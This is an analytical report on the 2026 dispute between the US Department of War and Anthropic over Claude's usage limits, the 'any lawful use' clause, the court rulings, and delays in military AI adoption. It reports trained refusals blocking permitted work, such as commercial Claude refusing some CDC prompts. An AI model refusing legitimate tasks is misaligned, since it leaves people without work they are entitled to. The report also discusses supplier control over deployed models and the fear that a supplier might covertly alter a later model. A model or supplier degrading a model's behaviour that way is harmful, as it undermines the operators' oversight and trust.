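| Trained refusal | Turn down a request on the spot, without the supplier's involvement | Detect a forbidden purpose behind an ordinary request |

Anthropic's commercial service has software that monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a reduced version, which gives prompts a risk score but can't block anything. Anthropic can't see the scores, read the prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, the company has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

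Anthropic would therefore learn of a breach only if somebody told it. Its best response would be to withhold the next model, which is a serious threat because the department wants new models within 30 days of their public release.

Training a model to refuse certain requests works even if the supplier never learns how the model is being used, but the model may be unable to tell a prohibited use from a permitted one. Suppose a program sends a model 3,000 pictures, asks which ones show missile launchers, and passes the coordinates to an armed drone. An analyst might set the same labelling task, so a model trained to refuse it would be useless to the analyst. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that commercial Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. A military planner who asked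 how nerve gas would drift across an air base might have the same trouble.

### "Any lawful use" and Memorandum 11

In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, issued on 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. Under such a clause, a supplier may not forbid a military use that the law allows. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

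The order clearly covers contracts and usage policies, but it is less clear on training. The same paragraph rejects models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Declining to rank targets is not an untruthful answer, so a supplier could sign the clause and still deliver a model that refuses tasks the contract permits.

Memorandum 11, which the White House issued in June, requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company has the technical ability to disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or to prevent its use. Agencies must also ensure that companies cannot make material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

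This test concerns what a supplier could do, regardless of what it intends. A supplier that could remotely switch off its model would fail even if it promised never to do so. Claude Gov, as the California court described it, has no such switch and would probably pass. A model that ran on the supplier's own servers would be harder to reconcile with the memorandum, since the supplier could cut off access. Trained refusals are a borderline case because they prevent some uses, but if the government has tested and accepted them, they give the supplier no new power to interfere later.

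The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This applies to subcontractors too. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each waiver to two of the President's assistants within 30 days. The word "repeatedly" suggests that a single refusal would not be enough, but the memorandum doesn't define what counts as a pattern.

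### The dispute with Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for them allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". While those limits were in force, the department gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

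The dispute began that autumn, in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to remove every usage restriction, and Anthropic agreed to drop all but the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer. Amodei wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. On surveillance, Anthropic thought that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

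Two episodes worsened relations, and the parties disagree about both. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

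On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which shuts a company out of sensitive procurement, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

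On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this restriction.

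Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. It rested partly on a four-page memo by Michael, which called Anthropic a "hostile party" and an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new draft contract.

#### Two laws and two courts

The department had used two separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, so the company filed two cases on 9 March.

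| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: left the designation in force |
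| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on nearly all claims | 25 September: for the department, 2–1 |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Section 3252 applies to covert sabotage, not to a company openly insisting on a contract term. It also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for public criticism, and had not given the company a proper chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that the company might "poison" a later version.

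That argument did better under the 2018 law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Katsas and Rao held that the government need not show a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes them as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department can't keep using old models forever. Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deceptive and subversive acts. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

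The majority's reading is so broad that a secretary could make a similar case against many software suppliers, since most release updates and keep some licence restrictions.

The two rulings can be reconciled on the meaning of "risk", because the laws define it differently, but they conflict more directly on free speech. The D.C. Circuit held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. The California court had found that Anthropic's public criticism was the decisive reason, partly because the restrictions had been in place for two years before anyone in the government called them a security risk.

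#### The position in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

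Until then, the designation under the 2018 law stands. The department excludes Claude, and its contractors may not use Claude in their work for the department. The California ruling protects Anthropic's other business, including sales to civilian agencies. MeriTalk described the same division in April, after the interim rulings.

The government has not behaved as if Anthropic were a saboteur. In April the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model with uses in cyber defence. According to news reports cited by the California court, the National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, had begun deploying it.

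### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in that agreement "safety theater". The memo is weak evidence of what the contract contains because an angry rival wrote it, but it suggests that OpenAI looked for protection in software as well as in contract language.

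The May agreements with OpenAI, Google and six other companies for classified networks presumably include the "any lawful use" clause or a similar one, because Hegseth had already ordered it for all AI contracts.

A contract with that clause can still mention autonomous weapons, but what it forbids depends on the wording. For example, it might forbid using the model to direct such weapons "where law or department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve a weapon that selects its own targets. Once they have done so, policy no longer requires a person to choose each target, and the contract would permit the use. Anthropic's similar-sounding restriction would forbid it regardless of who had approved the weapon.

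A software safeguard could be stricter than the contract, for example by blocking any request to steer an armed drone. But Memorandum 11 tells agencies to eliminate suppliers' power to prevent use, and a supplier that controlled the safeguard would have that power. The department could turn off a safeguard that it controlled itself.

Some of these companies' employees disagreed with their employers' approach, or at least with how Anthropic was treated. A group from OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed a brief supporting it, so the dispute was not simply between the military and technologists.

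### The government's argument

Hegseth, Michael and the government's lawyers have made their case in different ways, but it comes to this:

1. Elected leaders, and the laws that Congress passes, should set the limits on military force.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision for itself.
3. Its restriction could make a system fail, or make people hesitate, in the middle of a mission.
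4. A supplier that objects to what the military does might act on its objection when it trains the next model.
5. The department should therefore insist on any lawful use, and exclude suppliers that refuse.

Anthropic accepts the principle that elected leaders should make military decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that the Defense Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But most of the limits on autonomous weapons come from a department directive, not from Congress. The department's lawyers usually decide, out of public view, whether a use is lawful.

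A supplier's restriction amounts to a veto only if the department has no alternative. If one manufacturer refuses to certify its truck for a certain load, the Army can buy a different truck. But if all the companies with leading models adopted the same restriction, unelected companies would be setting American military policy. The department was closer to having no alternative than Hegseth's remark about other suppliers implied, since it had relied on Claude for classified work and took months to arrange replacements.

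The danger to missions is mostly hypothetical. A usage policy has no technical effect on a deployed model, and the government abandoned the claim that Anthropic could interfere with one. Michael's account of the December meeting is more worrying. A crew facing incoming missiles can't call a company for permission, and if Anthropic proposed this, the department was right to object. The two sides could have solved the problem by writing the exceptions into the contract beforehand.

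The government conceded that the next Claude model would be no riskier than any other "black box" system. Judge Rao also called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That opacity is a reason to test every supplier's models, including those from companies that signed. A company planning secret sabotage would be unlikely to start by arguing openly for months over contract terms. But a company that argues openly might also openly train its next model to refuse more requests, and testers who tried only the usual prompts could miss some of the refusals.

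Even if all four premises are true, they support only part of the conclusion. They justify buying from someone else, which both courts treated as the department's right. The case for stopping contractors from using Claude in military work depends heavily on the fear about future models. The premises do not justify forbidding those contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

### The supplier's argument

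Anthropic's case has a similar structure:

1. The developer knows where its model is unreliable.
2. Claude is not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, in which mistakes can kill.
3. The law has not caught up with what AI makes possible, especially in surveillance.
4. A company does not have to sell its product for a use that it thinks dangerous or wrong.
5. It may therefore keep a few narrow limits, and a customer who dislikes them can go elsewhere.

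The developer knows things about its models that the customer doesn't, and in an email of 15 January Amodei based the proposed limits on the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". But the department knows the weapon, the enemy and the terrain, and Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude. Neither could judge alone whether a drone guided by Claude would attack the right vehicles in a particular valley.

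Anthropic's claim about reliability is plausible, since even the newest models misjudge positions and miscount partly hidden objects in pictures. It may not remain true for long, because new models can fix the weaknesses of earlier ones. A supplier that limits use because of reliability should therefore specify a test that would lift the limit. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", an objection that no test could resolve. A company may act on its values, but its technical expertise doesn't give those values extra authority.

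The law might lag behind what AI makes possible. Suppose an agency lawfully buys location records from hundreds of phone apps. A model combines them with public photographs and court filings, and lists everyone who attended a protest and where each of them sleeps. This would once have taken too many analysts for anyone to attempt, so people's privacy depended on the amount of work involved as much as on the law.

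The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic's restriction would have constrained the department only if some of that surveillance is legal, and Parnell's assurance may not cover the legal part. Memorandum 11 leaves the same gap, because it prohibits only "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

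Critics of Anthropic can fairly reply that Congress should fix outdated laws. But Congress has been slow to do so, and suppliers have to decide what to sell in the meantime. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft defence bill is less specific on domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals.

Suppliers are less free to refuse a sale than they appear. Hegseth's two threats in February were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger to it, but either could have made refusal very expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Judge Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

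Anthropic's conclusion is strongest for limits that the customer knows about before buying, because the department can then plan around them or choose another model. It is weak for limits that a company adds once headquarters depend on its product. Anthropic's two restrictions were acceptable by this standard, since they had applied from the start and it was the department that sought a change. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

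### What "lawful" rules out

An "any lawful use" standard permits almost every use of autonomous weapons that Directive 3000.09 permits. No American statute bans a drone that searches an area and attacks people it identifies as enemy soldiers. The law of war limits what such a drone may attack, but the directive already requires compliance with that law.

The clause might allow more than the directive does. An officer who used an autonomous weapon without the required review would violate department policy, but not necessarily a statute or the law of war. If "lawful" covers only statutes and treaties, the supplier would have no grounds to object under the contract. Since the directive may change, a supplier that relies on the 2023 version should have the contract name that version and state that later changes do not loosen the contract's limits.

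Parnell's assurance doesn't fill this gap. He said the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate "without human involvement", but the department could count switching on a weapon as involvement.

Anthropic's term "lethal autonomous warfare" has a different weakness. It is not a category in the directive, and it is unclear whether it would cover a program that selects a target and then waits for a lieutenant to take four seconds to approve it. If it does, the restriction applies to much of the planning software that the department wants, but if it doesn't, the department could comply by adding a brief approval step.

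Congress could narrow what counts as "lawful" without changing any contract. If the Senate committee's draft became law, for example, a company that had signed an "any lawful use" clause could object to a use that had not gone through the senior reviews, because that use would no longer be lawful.

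## Risk aversion and the pace of adoption

A contract dispute kept Claude off GenAI.mil, but some insiders see fear as a bigger obstacle to adopting new technology. Bonnie Evangelista, who used to head acquisitions at the Department of Defense's chief AI office, calls the department's acquisition culture "pathologically risk-averse" in *The Greatest Threat to Acquisition Transformation Is Fear* (2026). Her experience makes this an informed judgment, though not a measurement.

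Officials are risk averse if they refuse or postpone something whose expected benefits to the department outweigh its expected harms. Other causes of delay can look the same from the outside. Suppose a brigade asks for a model to summarise its maintenance reports and still has none a year later. The official in charge may fear being blamed for a leak. Or the official may have found that the model invents part numbers and asked for a fix, which is justified caution. Perhaps nobody knows whether the rules allow the brigade to put maintenance reports into the model. Or the official may have approved the request months ago, and the brigade is still waiting for money, computing power or usable data.

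Telling people to be bolder helps only if fear is holding them back. It does not fix a shortage of computers, and it does harm if the official was right about the part numbers.

### Why waiting is the safe choice

Before software can run on a department network, a senior "authorizing official" must grant it an authorization to operate, which is a formal security approval. According to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), these officials answer for breaches, so approving software quickly exposes them if something goes wrong, but no mechanism holds them accountable for the consequences of delay. Refusing approval or asking for another document is legally safe, and the extra work they demand is paid for from someone else's budget.

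In a hypothetical case, a tool would save a thousand people an hour each per week but have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a serious leak. The department might accept that risk, but the official who approves the tool would get no credit for the saved hours and most of the blame for a leak. Waiting would be safer for the official even if the chance of a leak were one in a million. Incentives like these can delay safe tools about as much as dangerous ones.

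Delay can also kill people. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that software was the reason "a bunch of civilians had died", while fixes for known problems waited for authorization. The quotation doesn't identify the incident, so outsiders can't check the claim, but the mechanism is plausible because troops keep using the faulty version while an official holds back a fix.

Some of the imbalance is deliberate. The department separates security approval from purchasing so that cost and deadlines don't override security. Authorizing officials also have a practical reason to demand every safeguard before they sign, because a programme may stop working on security once it is approved. That worry is reasonable, even if it leads to long delays.

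### Earlier platforms

The department at first mostly restricted ChatGPT and similar tools. In September 2023 the Space Force paused its members' use of web-based generative models, citing data security, and the Navy advised against using commercial models for operations. Both decisions were reasonable at the time, since an employee who pasted a document into a public chatbot was sending it to a company's servers. The restrictions became harder to defend the longer staff had no approved alternative.

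Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Task Force Lima in August 2023 to find suitable uses for generative models and study their risks. In June 2024 the Air Force launched NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot on the department's unclassified network. The Army blocked it from its own network in 2025 over data security, although its staff handled much the same kind of paperwork as the Air Force's.

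### The path to use

Nobody knows how long the whole process takes. Carroll searched public and internal government records for baseline figures on authorization and found none. Measurements also differ, because programme managers count from the contract award and authorizing officials count from the day they receive a complete file. The delays below overlap, so adding them up would give a misleading total.

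#### Contract

The military has to agree on terms with a supplier before it can use a commercial model. More than half of the 1,235 people surveyed for MITRE's *State of Warfighting Acquisition Survey* (2026) lacked full confidence in the acquisition system's ability to deliver. The survey measured opinions rather than delays, and there is no good figure for how much this step delays adoption.

Vague contracts also cause delays later. Carroll cites a 2021 review in which three of five weapon programmes had signed contracts without specific cybersecurity requirements. Contractors were told little more than to be "cyber resilient", and had to renegotiate when they learned what the authorizing official actually required.

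#### Security authorization

The programme must first find an authorizing official who has the right powers and is available. There is no central directory of these officials, and at least one programme faced a backlog of more than a year. The programme then rates the sensitivity of its data and selects security requirements from a federal catalogue of more than 1,000, several hundred of which usually apply. It implements and documents the safeguards, assessors check the system, and the official decides whether to authorize it. Somebody must then keep monitoring the system, because updates can introduce new weaknesses.

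Estimates of how long authorization takes vary widely. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) gives three to six months or longer for the Army, Navy and Air Force. *Policy says move faster* (Second Front Systems, 2026) gives 12 to 18 months or longer, and none of the officials in its survey of 200 reported less than six months. Second Front, which sells software that speeds up authorization, commissioned the survey. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) gives very similar figures, but they apparently come from the same survey and so aren't independent confirmation. Carroll reports that a cybersecurity firm's own projects took up to 36 months.

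Experience probably explains much of the variation in how long it takes to get an authorization to operate (ATO). Claims of an "ATO in a day" refer to programmes that already have automated security checks and a working relationship with an authorizing official. Newcomers spend much of their time early on finding the right official and working out what that official wants.

A military service could save months by accepting another service's approval, a practice known as reciprocity. In Second Front's survey, 97 percent of officials thought that more reciprocity would speed up approvals, but 44 percent considered the department's version largely "aspirational". Matt Conner, the company's security chief and a former authorizing official, sums up the common attitude as "If we didn't do it, I don't trust it". This distrust is the clearest sign of risk aversion in the approval process. But officials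 also use different forms and often can't find or open one another's files, and accepting more risk wouldn't fix those problems.

#### Testing

Security reviewers check whether software endangers the network. Testers also need to find out whether the model does its job, because a secure model can still recommend the wrong port. There is no published figure for the delay this testing adds.

Some of the work is repeated. Courtney gives the example of a model that the Air Force has certified for monitoring aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, the Navy's testers would start again and would not have to read the Air Force's evidence. They would be right to test the model on ships' turbines, but they would have no reason to ignore what the Air Force had learned.

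#### Data, computing power and people

An approved model still needs usable data. Hegseth complained in January that too much of the department's data was "stranded" in separate programmes and databases, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Even when two services can share data, they may have labelled it differently, and staff must reconcile the labels before they can retrain or test a model. The department sometimes lacks the right to use data from its own operations because its contracts left that right with the supplier.

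According to Kane and Chaudhry, security accreditation for the department's own computing facilities takes six to 18 months, or more than two years for classified or complex ones. A new engineer can wait most of a year for a security clearance. Users also need training, and the course for GenAI.mil had a waiting list in June. Most of these delays have little to do with fear. Accepting more risk could shorten an accreditation, but the department would still need trained engineers and data centres.

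### ChatGPT's seven months

OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the project on 9 February, and ChatGPT went live 203 days later, on 31 August. Officials had to build a separate environment for it, which meant finding computing power, keeping track of users' security conditions and compiling the data the model would use. A former defence official told Nextgov that the process was "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, builds the environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could break in or the model could get out.

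These are sensible things to check before more than a million people start pasting in controlled information. But the public accounts don't break the 203 days down into testing, engineering and waiting for sign-off, so it's unclear how much of the delay was necessary.

Hegseth promised in January that Grok would join the platform "later this month", but it arrived seven months late, on the same day as ChatGPT. The tool had the secretary's public support, so fear among the department's leaders was clearly not the cause, and the obstacle must lie lower in the department. Officials there may have been cautious, but a shortage of computers or the time the work required could also explain the delay.

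The seven-month delay probably did limited harm, because staff already had Gemini for the same kinds of office work. It would have done much more harm if they had had no approved model.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January treats delay as the greater danger. It was the department's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). The 2023 version also called for rapid adoption of commercial models, but the new one has stronger tools to enforce this.

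The strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. It also sets a target of fielding the latest models within 30 days of their public release and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Other measures make delay riskier for officials. An office that denies the chief AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days. Officials rank AI projects by speed and impact, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

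The strategy's list of "blockers" includes data sharing, authorizations, contracting, and "test and evaluation and certification". It is a mistake to group testing with administrative delays, because three months of testing might reveal that a model confuses buses with missile launchers, while nobody learns anything about the software by waiting for paperwork.

Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement lawyer, calls the 30-day target "an extraordinary pace" and points out that the strategy mentions no compensating controls for waivers (quoted in WashingtonExec, 2026). If the board waived a long accuracy test, for example, it could substitute a smaller, closely supervised trial, but the strategy does not require this.

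The limits of the board's power are also unclear. It can waive much of the local paperwork that officials have added to security authorizations, but not the federal law behind them. The strategy leaves open whether a board reporting to an under secretary could also waive the weapons reviews in Directive 3000.09, which a deputy secretary signed.

Courtney criticizes the board for dealing with obstacles one at a time, after they arise. A standing rule that let one service accept another's approval by default would do more. Kane and Chaudhry add that a waiver from a board cannot fix a shortage of engineers or computers. They report that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. But GenAI.mil, one of those projects, already had a huge number of users, and the department had launched Agent Network in June. Launching software, though, does not show that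 it works for the people who will use it.

The strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it, but Hegseth doesn't define the word and may have meant agreement among the department's offices. If so, the sentence is fairly sensible, because waiting for every office to agree can cause long delays. If he meant the technical sense, he is claiming that moving too slowly is riskier than using models that sometimes behave in unwanted ways, which may be true for some uses but not others.

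### Comparing delay with error

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, the department can release a model now or wait ten weeks for a test. The test would find and fix a fault that makes the model wrong in an extra 2 percent of cases. If the department released the model now, staff would use it 1,000 times over those ten weeks and save five hours each time.

In one case the model drafts routine reports, and in the other it nominates fixed buildings for air strikes. Reviewers who are not rushed catch six in ten of the wrong nominations. Correcting a caught error takes 20 hours in both cases.

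| | Routine report | Strike on a fixed building |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of waiting ten weeks | 5,000 staff hours | 5,000 staff hours |
| Extra errors without the test | 20 | 20 |
| Errors that staff can correct | 20 | 12 |
| Errors that nobody can undo | 0 | 8 wrong strikes |
| Cost of releasing now | 400 staff hours | 240 staff hours and 8 wrong strikes |

For the reports, the loss from waiting is more than twelve times the loss from the errors. The department should release the model now, and should do so at any extra error rate below 25 percent.

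For the strikes, releasing now would make sense only if avoiding a wrong strike were worth less than about 600 staff hours, or 15 weeks of one analyst's time, and hardly anyone would value it so low. The error rate, the delay and the hours saved are the same in both columns. The answer changes because a strike, unlike an error in a report, is irreversible.

Delay can also do irreversible harm. A building will normally still be there in ten weeks, but a missile launcher may fire within minutes. Suppose the model would find 50 launchers that people would otherwise have missed, and each would have fired a missile that killed two people. Waiting would then lead to 100 deaths. Hurried reviewers catch only 4 of the 20 wrong nominations, so if each of the 16 wrong strikes kills five people, releasing the model now would lead to 80 deaths. Releasing it now would be better, but only narrowly. At an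 extra error rate of 3 percent instead of 2, the wrong strikes would kill 120 people and waiting would be better.

The department would need some testing to know which side of that line it was on. The main weakness of the strategy's claim is that it assumes an answer that depends on the error rate, which testing measures. Delay can do more harm in wartime, but a mistaken strike is still just as hard to undo.

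The comparison doesn't justify every delay to a targeting tool, because it holds only if the test finds the fault. Carroll describes assessors who don't understand AI systems and fall back on completed checklists, which she calls "compliance theater". Ten weeks of that would have the same drawbacks as ten weeks of effective testing but prevent none of the wrong strikes. Office tools also still need some checks. A leak of controlled information is irreversible, so a security test for ChatGPT can be worth waiting for even if a long accuracy test isn't.

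Kane and Chaudhry make a similar distinction. They would give frequently updated models provisional security approval and monitor them continuously, but would keep a separate test of whether a model does what its supplier says it does, which they call a gate that "cannot be relaxed". That rule is right for a targeting cell but too strict for a tool that drafts leave requests, whose users can find most of its faults without much harm.

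### Unclear rules and the jump in use

Emil Michael attributes slow adoption mostly to a lack of clear information rather than fear. He told an audience in June that the department had only 80,000 AI users before GenAI.mil because people didn't know where to find the tools or what they could do with them, and "the rules were unclear", DefenseScoop reported. Six months later he put the number at 1.5 million.

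A jump that large is hard to explain if most employees were deeply afraid of AI. As Michael said, many already used it at home. But the department changed several things at once. It supplied a much more convenient tool, advertised it on people's screens, and had the secretary tell them to use it. The secretary's order may have mattered as much as the rules, because it gives some protection to employees who make mistakes while following it. Evangelista asks for the same kind of protection, or "top cover", for procurement officials, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Leaders Must Give ‘Top Cover’ for Risk-Taking, DOW Official Says*.

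The figures suggest that lack of access and unclear rules held back ordinary office use, and that the department fixed much of that quickly. They provide little evidence about authorizing officials, who face different incentives from an employee drafting a job description. They provide even less about planning or targeting on classified networks, where mistakes do more harm and computing power is scarcer.

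Usage figures also can't show whether the answers were right, whether checking them took more time than the model saved, or whether people stopped using the tool for work it did badly. Someone who doesn't use the platform may be afraid of it, or may have a job, such as repairing helicopters, that doesn't require it. These gaps matter because Hegseth wants to base future funding decisions mainly on measures of usage and "mission impact", and usage is much easier to count. An office that wants to keep its budget could raise its usage figures by telling everyone to log in each morning, even if the tool didn't help them.

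### Fewer testers

Department leaders have cut testing while pushing for speed, so excessive caution is no longer the only danger. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. He said the office performed redundant functions that "do not support agility or resource efficiency", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Former senior officials said the cuts might speed up fielding but could remove an important independent check.

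The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has since examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Its figures add up to 89 authorized civilian positions at the testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by the following January. A letter from lawmakers, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), puts the total before the cuts at 126 and doesn't mention the partial recovery. On either count, the testing office lost about half its positions or more.

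The number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173, and the staff cuts were only one of several reasons. GAO found that, even with the shorter list, the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The changes streamlined some processes, but staff also lost access for about two months to the central store of test data, which a contractor had managed.

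According to the lawmakers' letter, GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls". Commanders can often work around a fault they know about, for example by keeping a drone away from roads if it mistakes lorries for tanks, but they can't do this if testers haven't recorded the fault.

The proposed two-thirds cut to the office's budget would make it even harder for the office to take on the extra work the Senate committee wants to give it.

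These cuts affect language models less directly than weapons, because the office was never set up to test a general-purpose model that changes every few months. Kane and Chaudhry argue that no part of the department can independently test such models on the necessary scale, and that the department relies too heavily on suppliers' own benchmarks. Congress had authorized an AI testing sandbox and a team to assess models across the department, but by August the deadlines had passed and neither existed.

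Compressed testing could even slow adoption. Kane and Chaudhry point out that if nobody has worked out where a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and stop using it. They also cite 2024 Army evaluations in which Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are old and concern image recognition, not language models. But an officer who remembers them has good reason to hesitate until a newer test shows that the concern no longer applies.

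The department's rules for AI-written software, which took effect in September, show how it can allow a risky tool before it is perfect. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the rules encourage developers to use AI but treat the code it writes as "unverified input". Developers remain accountable for that code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to security or safety.

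Authorizing officials could work under a similar arrangement. The department could publish how long each application has waited, which check the official is waiting for, and what harm that check might prevent. Officials would then have to explain holding up a leave-request tool for a year or approving a targeting tool in a week without testing it.
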